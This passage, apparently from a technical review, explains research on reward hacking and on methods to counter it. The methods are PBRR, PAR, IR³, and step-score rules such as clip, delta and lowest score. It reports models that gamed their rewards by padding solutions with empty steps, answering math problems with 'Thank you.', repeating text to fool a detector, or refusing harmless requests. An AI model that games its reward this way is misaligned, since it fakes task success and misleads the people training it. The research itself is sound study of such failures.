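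Lowering the reward for the exploit is better than raising the reward for the alternative because the reference policy may not be very good. In the tomato grid, where a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, the reference policy visited only three of the tomatoes. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out the second and third parts of the loss, the network gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. The agent then copied that policy and never explored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

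This design suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour, the flaw behind most known exploits. It doesn't depend on the proxy having that flaw, because λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the method collects more pairs that the proxy ranked correctly. In tests with proxies that gave too little reward to good behaviour, PBRR did at least as well as the other methods, though it needed more comparisons in the tomato grid. When it started from a random reward function in that grid, it never came close to the best policy.

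### How well the repair worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators from Pan and colleagues' benchmark, and on a harder layout of the tomato grid. Training on the original proxy reward produced an exploit in all four environments.

| Environment | Source of the reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitating a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
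| Pandemic | Imitating real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Imitating a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato grid | Training on a layout with fewer tomatoes | 361 |

They compared PBRR with five alternatives. One used no preferences and trained on the proxy reward with a penalty for visiting different states from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The other two learned a correction to the proxy, as PBRR does, but with the standard loss.

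After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three of the four environments and level with the best one in the traffic environment. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, and its policies also outperformed the reference policy in each. The alternatives were less stable, and their true returns often fell after a new batch of preferences. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have no way of noticing these drops.

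Both the loss and the choice of comparisons contributed to PBRR's performance. With the standard loss, PBRR was less stable and reached lower returns in every environment. Using PBRR's loss in the two other correction methods made them as efficient as PBRR only in the traffic environment. One of those methods compared only its own runs with one another. In the tomato grid, all of these runs headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned to value the tomatoes on the way there but not the others.

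The original results came from three random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran six more seeds for PBRR and the four alternatives that learn from preferences, although these runs covered fewer rounds in three environments. With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each of these alternatives in at least one round in every environment except traffic. None of them was significantly better than PBRR once it had received its first preferences.

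A more serious limitation is that a program made the choices instead of people, because asking experts would have cost too much. It chose according to the true reward, with some random errors. The pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons per round, each between two complete runs of 192 steps, and real people might judge such long records much less reliably. In the tomato grid, performance clearly fell when the choices were made noisier, enough to lower the program's accuracy on a pair from, for example, 90 percent to 75 percent.

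Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on how much return PBRR loses while it is learning, but the proof applies to a different version from the one they used in the four environments. The version in the proof sometimes compares other pairs of policies to explore more widely, which requires a calculation that is impractical in those environments.

A second theorem does cover the tested version. It states that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By that point, people have compared the two policies' runs, and the repaired reward agrees with all of their choices. The trained policy is the best one under that reward, so people can't have preferred the reference policy's runs. The proof assumes that people never make mistakes, that they compare every possible pair of runs, and that they judge a run by how far its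 actions fell short of the best ones. In the experiments, the simulated choices had errors and depended on total reward instead.

Even if these assumptions hold, the repair can stop too early. Suppose an agent makes one choice among four actions:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C (reference policy) | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 9 |

The first policy chooses A. A person prefers C, so the network lowers A below C, and the next policy chooses B. The person prefers B to C, which agrees with the proxy, so the repair ends there. No policy ever chooses D, the best action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case and fix it with wider exploration, which they left out of the main experiments.

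### Does the exploit come back somewhere else?

A repaired reward is still a proxy, and removing one exploit may just make another the best policy. Suppose the looping agent could also get 1.8 per step by circling a second spot, which is worth 18. While the first loop gives 2 per step, an agent that has learned the best policy never uses the second. Once a correction cuts the first loop to 1 per step, the second becomes the best policy, because finishing is worth only 16.4. The theorem on hackable pairs implies that something like this is nearly always possible.

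Learning from preferences can also create an exploit that the written reward didn't have. In the tomato grid, one of the methods that learned a reward from scratch was trained on many comparisons in which the run that visited more tomatoes was preferred. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was given whenever the agent was at a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent therefore stayed at a single tomato.

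PBRR partly protects against both problems because it repeats the comparison. If a correction drives the agent to a second loop, the next round compares that loop with the reference policy and lowers its reward too. But this catches only exploits the policy finds during a round. To check for others, a designer can freeze the reward and train new policies on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McKinney and colleagues, who found that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail when a new policy trains on them from scratch.

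The repaired rewards mostly passed this test. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin-dosing tasks, new policies with different random seeds came close to the best achievable true return, so the repair also worked for policies other than the one trained alongside it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then continued training for longer than they had during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies did as well as before or better, but the insulin policies eventually got worse.

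The insulin result is what we would expect if the objection is right. The paper doesn't describe what the declining policies did, so they may have found a new exploit or returned to saving money on insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the repair holds only for roughly as much optimisation as was used to make it. A developer who wants to train for longer, or to train a more capable agent, would need further rounds of comparison with that agent.

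## Does reshaping the reward reduce exploitation in language models?

Preference-Based Reward Repair needs new comparisons from people in every round. For language models, it takes much less work to keep the reward model as it is and pass its scores through a fixed formula before using them in training.

### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such formulas, and they revised the paper in 2026. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model.) Their own formula, Preference as Reward (PAR), starts from a reference answer that the untrained model writes to the same prompt. It subtracts the reference answer's score and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards 0 and 1:

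new reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(answer) − r(reference answer)))

Reward models are trained with the same formula, so the new reward is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the answer to the reference. An answer that scores 2 points higher than the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. If there are several reference answers, PAR averages the results.

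The subtraction matters because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Suppose the untrained model's answers score about 6. Without the subtraction, an improvement from 6 to 8 would raise the reward by only 0.002, because the sigmoid is almost flat at those scores. With the subtraction, the same improvement raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.88. In the experiments, a sigmoid without the subtraction did much worse. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten.

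Fu and colleagues tested the formulas by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better of two answers about 70 percent of the time. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate and the score from 0 to 10 that DeepSeek-V3 gave each model on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

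| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Running mean subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid (the logarithm of a centred sigmoid) | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Min-max (rescaled by the lowest and highest scores so far) | 67.0 | 4.88 |
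| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. One model trained on raw scores answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and celestial words. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length without giving any prices.

The table exaggerates PAR's practical advantage because it compares every method after the same amount of training, while a developer can stop early, before the answers get worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the best win rate a model reaches during training. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. When they doubled the training length, the PAR model stayed fairly stable while the min-max model got worse.

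PAR's lead over min-max is also modest, at 3.8 percentage points. The earlier abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* claimed a lead of at least 5 points over all competing methods.

### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on four models, using a dataset of conversations about helpfulness. They used PPO, A2C (a simpler algorithm that also trains a critic to predict returns) and GRPO, the DeepSeek method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The table shows the win rate against the untrained model, this time judged by GPT-5-nano.

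| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined, PAR kept improving | Raw fell to 40%, PAR stayed near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to zero, PAR stable | Raw fell to zero, PAR improved slightly | Both declined slightly late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed, PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell to 52%, PAR ended near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both improved | Both stable, with little gain | Raw reached 84%, PAR 81% |

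PAR helped most where raw scores led to a collapse, which happened only with PPO and A2C. Both algorithms use a critic, which GRPO lacks, and Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic because it predicts very large rewards poorly.

GRPO's normalization may be another reason for the smaller effect, though this is an inference. Suppose four answers have scores of 8, 8, 12 and 12 after the reference score is subtracted. The sigmoid turns these into 0.99966 and 0.99999, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now tiny, and this restores the gap. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 with or without the sigmoid.

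The fourth algorithm in the study was DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It computes no separate reward to transform. On Llama3.1-8B, it reached a win rate of about 74 percent, well above both GRPO runs. For ordinary conversation data, a developer may therefore do as well without a reward model.

All these win rates come from language models acting as judges. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers from the Gemma2-2B run with PPO and PAR. One preferred the trained model in 70.0 percent of pairs and the other in 71.5 percent, close to the judge's 68.5 percent, and each agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs. This check supports the second set of results, but it doesn't test DeepSeek-V3, which judged the comparison of formulas.

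### Why PAR helps when the exploit still scores highest

The sigmoid always gives a higher reward to an answer with a higher score, so if the reward model gives its highest score to an exploit, that exploit still earns the highest reward under PAR. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, a model would learn the same exploit with PAR as without it.

PAR does change how some other policies rank. Suppose one policy gets a centred score of 10 half the time and −2 the other half, while another always gets 2. The inconsistent policy has the higher average score, 4 against 2. After the sigmoid, the inconsistent policy averages 0.56 and the consistent one averages 0.88.

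The larger difference appears once training includes a KL penalty. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a standard result about where such training leads. The policy with the highest reward after the penalty gives each answer a probability

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(R / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The exponential shows how many times more likely the reward makes one answer relative to another.

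Suppose β is 0.1 and an exploit and an honest answer have centred scores of 10 and 2. With raw scores, training multiplies the odds of the exploit against the honest answer by e^((10 − 2)/0.1) = e^80, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. With PAR, the rewards are 0.99995 and 0.88080, so the factor is e^1.19, or about 3.3.

If the reference policy produces the honest answer 100,000 times as often as the exploit, the policy trained on raw scores will produce the exploit practically every time, while the PAR policy will still produce about 30,000 honest answers for each exploit. PAR's rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the ratio between any two answers by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000.

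PAR gives weaker protection against exploits with moderate scores. If an exploit scores 2 and the honest answer scores 0, the factor is still about 45. PAR also can't distinguish an exploit from an excellent answer, so it limits the gain from an honest answer that deserves a 10 as much as the gain from an exploit that scores 10.

This may do little harm in practice, because very high scores are a poor measure of quality. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences stopped matching the judge's once the reward model's rose above about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference answer.

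The KL formula can't fully explain the experiments, however. The main runs used a much weaker penalty (β = 0.005). At that strength, PAR's factor for scores of 10 and 2 is about 2 × 10¹⁰, so many exploits would take over if training went on long enough. The runs must have ended well before that point. PAR probably delayed the exploits by giving less reward for further increases in already high scores. Raising a centred score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.00003.

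### Why clipping failed

Clipping also keeps the reward within limits, yet its win rate was zero. Judging from the formula, this is probably because the limits move. They lie one standard deviation either side of the running mean of the scores. With a standard deviation of 2, the highest possible reward is 2 when the mean is 0, but 10 once exploits have raised the mean to 8. PAR instead compares every answer with the untrained model's answers, which don't change during training.

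Fu and colleagues also reduced reward hacking by capping the raw score at 5. The cap gives all answers that score above 5 the same reward, so exploits in that range earn no more than good honest answers. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar benefit.

The success of min-max scaling suggests that the size of the reward matters more than the S-shape. If the lowest and highest scores stay the same, min-max scaling only subtracts one constant and divides by another, which preserves the ranking of policies. But it makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. If scores range from −10 to 10, dividing them by 20 has the same effect as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation would usually shrink the scores much less, which may be why that method failed.

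The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so an answer that scores 10 points below its reference point gets a reward of about −10. Very low rewards could make the critic's task harder, as very high ones do. The 2025 abstract recommended only an upper bound on the reward, but the revised paper recommends a bounded reward.

Fu and colleagues also prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of returns to 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments use a discount factor of 0.999, which makes this limit one million, too loose to explain much about why training was stable.

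### Penalising the exploitable part of the score

A transformation of the total score treats a point for accuracy the same as a point for padding. Beigi and colleagues try to separate the two with IR³, a method for repairing a model that has already learned to exploit its reward.

The method doesn't need the original reward model. It trains a new network to score one answer from the model after RLHF above four answers from the model before RLHF. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to whatever RLHF made more common, including any exploits. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks each score down into contributions from many separate features of the answer.

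To find the exploitable features, the researchers collect roughly 100 to 500 examples of known hacking. They flag a feature if it raises the score on these examples and if its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a test on models that wrote overlong answers, the flagged features included repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. This splits the reconstructed reward into a clean part and an exploitable part, and the researchers retrain the model on

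new reward = clean part − η × exploitable part

where η sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that a padded answer has a clean part of 3.5 and an exploitable part of 3.0, while a concise answer has 3.8 and 0.4. The reconstructed reward prefers the padded answer, 6.5 against 4.2. With η at 1, the concise answer wins by 3.4 to 0.5. Unlike PAR, this can change which answer is best, so it is a form of reward repair.

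Beigi and colleagues also tried dropping the exploitable part without penalising it, and limiting it with an adjustable weight, as in the Lagrangian methods for control tasks. They tested three problems, one for each column of the table. The first column gives the true reward in an artificial task where it was known. The second gives the win rate against answers of the same length, for a model that had learned to write too much. The third gives the share of harmless requests that an overcautious model refused.

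| Training | True reward | Win rate at equal length (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 53.8 | 19.5 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 56.2 | 16.8 |
| IR³, exploitable part dropped | 4.21 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| IR³, exploitable part penalised | 4.38 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| IR³, exploitable part limited | 4.35 | 68.5 | 8.8 |

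Penalising the exploitable part did better than dropping it on all three measures. The model also refused slightly more harmful requests (91.2 percent, up from 89.8), so the reduction in needless refusals did not come from the model becoming less careful in general.

IR³ has an advantage over the general methods in the table because it learns from labelled examples of the exploit it is meant to remove, but this means somebody must already have noticed the exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the method begins only after a full round of RLHF. The tests don't show whether longer training against the repaired reward would produce exploits that use features nobody flagged.

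### How adding up step scores rewards padding

Reward models usually score a finished answer. For mathematics, developers can instead train a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. A verifiable reward gives a long solution with one mistake the same zero as nonsense, whereas step scores could show which step was wrong.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that the obvious way to use these scores, adding the score of every step to a verifiable reward, harmed training. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, on mathematics problems this way, its accuracy fell from 24.9 to 11.2 percent after one pass through the data. Training with a verifiable reward alone raised it from 24.9 to 30.6 percent after five passes.

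The model had learned to write large numbers of useless steps. In one solution, it worked through the problem as usual and then added steps of a single word or an emoji. These steps received small positive scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the examples shown, and the total return reached 146.42. A correct final answer was worth 5, so 25 such steps at 0.2 each added as much to the return as solving the problem.

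The way Gao and colleagues labelled their training data probably contributed. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution eight times from that point and counted the step as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step after a good start can easily pass this test because the model can still reach the right answer from there.

They proposed two changes to the reward. The clip method subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. A good step then earns nothing, and a bad step loses reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. The delta method pays the difference between successive scores:

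reward for a step = its score − the next step's score

The last step gets no reward from the process reward model, and the step before it gets its full score. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1 (0.9 − 0.8), −0.15 (0.8 − 0.95) and 0.95. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel, as potentials do in potential-based shaping. Padding therefore adds nothing to the total.

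The delta method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. From any point on, its step rewards add up to the score of the next step, which the model chooses, rather than to an amount fixed by the starting state. The model can therefore still gain by writing a step that merely looks good. If a correct answer is worth 5 and scores range from 0 to 1, the highest possible step score could outweigh a drop of up to 20 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

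The first column gives accuracy on the mathematics test when the model always chose its most likely next token, and the second gives accuracy when it sampled at random.

| Reward | Most likely tokens (%) | Random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With summed step scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
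| With clip and delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Clip and delta prevented the damage but improved little on the verifiable reward. Across six models, when each always picked the most likely next token, accuracy with both methods ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 0.9 points higher than with the verifiable reward alone.

### Rewarding progress towards a solution

A step can be correct without bringing a solution any closer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore scored a step by how much it changes the chance of success. They measure this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step:

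reward for a step = prover's chance of success after it − prover's chance before it

If the prover succeeds 30 percent of the time before a step and 50 percent after it, the step earns a reward of 0.2. A step that only restates the question earns about zero, even if it is correct.

The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can recover from a bad step, and a very weak one fails even after a good step, so both give nearly every step a reward of zero. The model in training is also unsuitable as its own prover. Standard training methods already calculate how each step changes the model's chance of success, so adding these values as an extra reward would produce the same updates as rewarding only the final result.

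Setlur and colleagues relate the idea to potential functions. If the values were exact, the step rewards for a whole solution would add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success, which would only give more weight to a correct answer. Their method instead credits each step only with its own progress, so it gives up the guarantee that potential functions provide in return for more specific feedback.

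In practice, a trained network predicts the progress, because running the prover at every step would be too slow. Training with these predictions improved accuracy by more than 6 percent over training with a model that scored only the final answer, and it needed about a sixth to a fifth as much data. These results don't show how reliable the predictions remain when a model learns to exploit them.

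### Using the lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that most exploits of process reward models come from summing step scores. In one of their training examples, the model spent three steps on a plan and six on a flawed attempt to carry it out. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model could raise its reward by planning without ever attempting a solution.

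The PURE method uses the lowest step score instead of the sum of the step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive zero. A model can then improve its reward only by improving its weakest step.

The following example compares the four rules. An honest solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The padded versions add ten extra steps before the last step, and the empty answer is one meaningless step that the process reward model wrongly scores at 0.95. The clip threshold is 0.8, and the totals leave out any reward for a correct final answer.

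| Rule | Honest solution | Padding that scores 0.5 | Padding that scores 0.95 | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 0.95 |
| Clip | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Padding a solution with extra steps raises the reward only when the reward is the sum of the step scores. When the reward is the lowest step score, however, an empty answer earns more than an honest solution, because each additional step is another chance of a low score.

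Cheng and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when they added a verifiable reward for some of the problems. With the lowest score, training was stable for more than 200 steps, but at about step 270 the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not take into account that no solution followed.

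Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems and relying on step scores for the rest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report the average accuracy of the best saved version on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.5 |
| Verifiable reward only | 48.3 |
| Step scores only | 49.3 |
| Step scores, with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

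Most of the mixed reward's gain over step scores alone came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.6 percentage points. The mixed reward also helped two other models, by 2 and 3 points. Its clearest benefit is that training stayed stable when most problems had only step scores.

Even the mixed reward could fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five steps. Giving no reward to solutions that a detector flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

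Another way to combine the two kinds of reward is to reward reasoning only when the result is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method for programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on the result of running the program. An empty answer then gets no reward, but a model could still pad a correct solution if the reward for reasoning favours padding.

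### Process reward models under stronger pressure

Later work has confirmed that changing how step scores are combined does not make the scores reliable. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists exploits such as reasoning without solving the problem, using too few steps, repeating text and reaching the right answer through wrong logic.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open process reward models. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the last step's score. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score.

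The Skywork and Qwen models were both good at ignoring changes of style, such as rewording or extra length, but each missed some errors in logic. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the Skywork model usually lowered its score by about 0.8, while the Qwen model mostly kept the score high.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, such a string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but for the Qwen model, the search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. They suggest that the lowest-score rule protected the Qwen model, because text that raised one step's score lowered another's.

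That protection did not carry over to reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small language model on competition problems with only the step scores as a reward. Rewards rose above 0.9, but accuracy stayed below 4 percent, and the researchers attributed about 43 percent of the increase in reward to style. With the Skywork model as the judge, the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen model, it avoided mistakes by writing very little. The problems were very hard for a model of this size, so low accuracy was likely in any case, but the experiment still shows that rewards can become nearly perfect without a comparable improvement in the answers.

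Changing how the process reward model learns may delay exploitation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares ordinary process reward models with ones that learn without labels for individual steps. The policy took much longer to exploit the unsupervised model, and until then it stayed closer to the reference policy. Eventually the policy learned to put an entire solution into one long step, leaving the reward model only one step to score.
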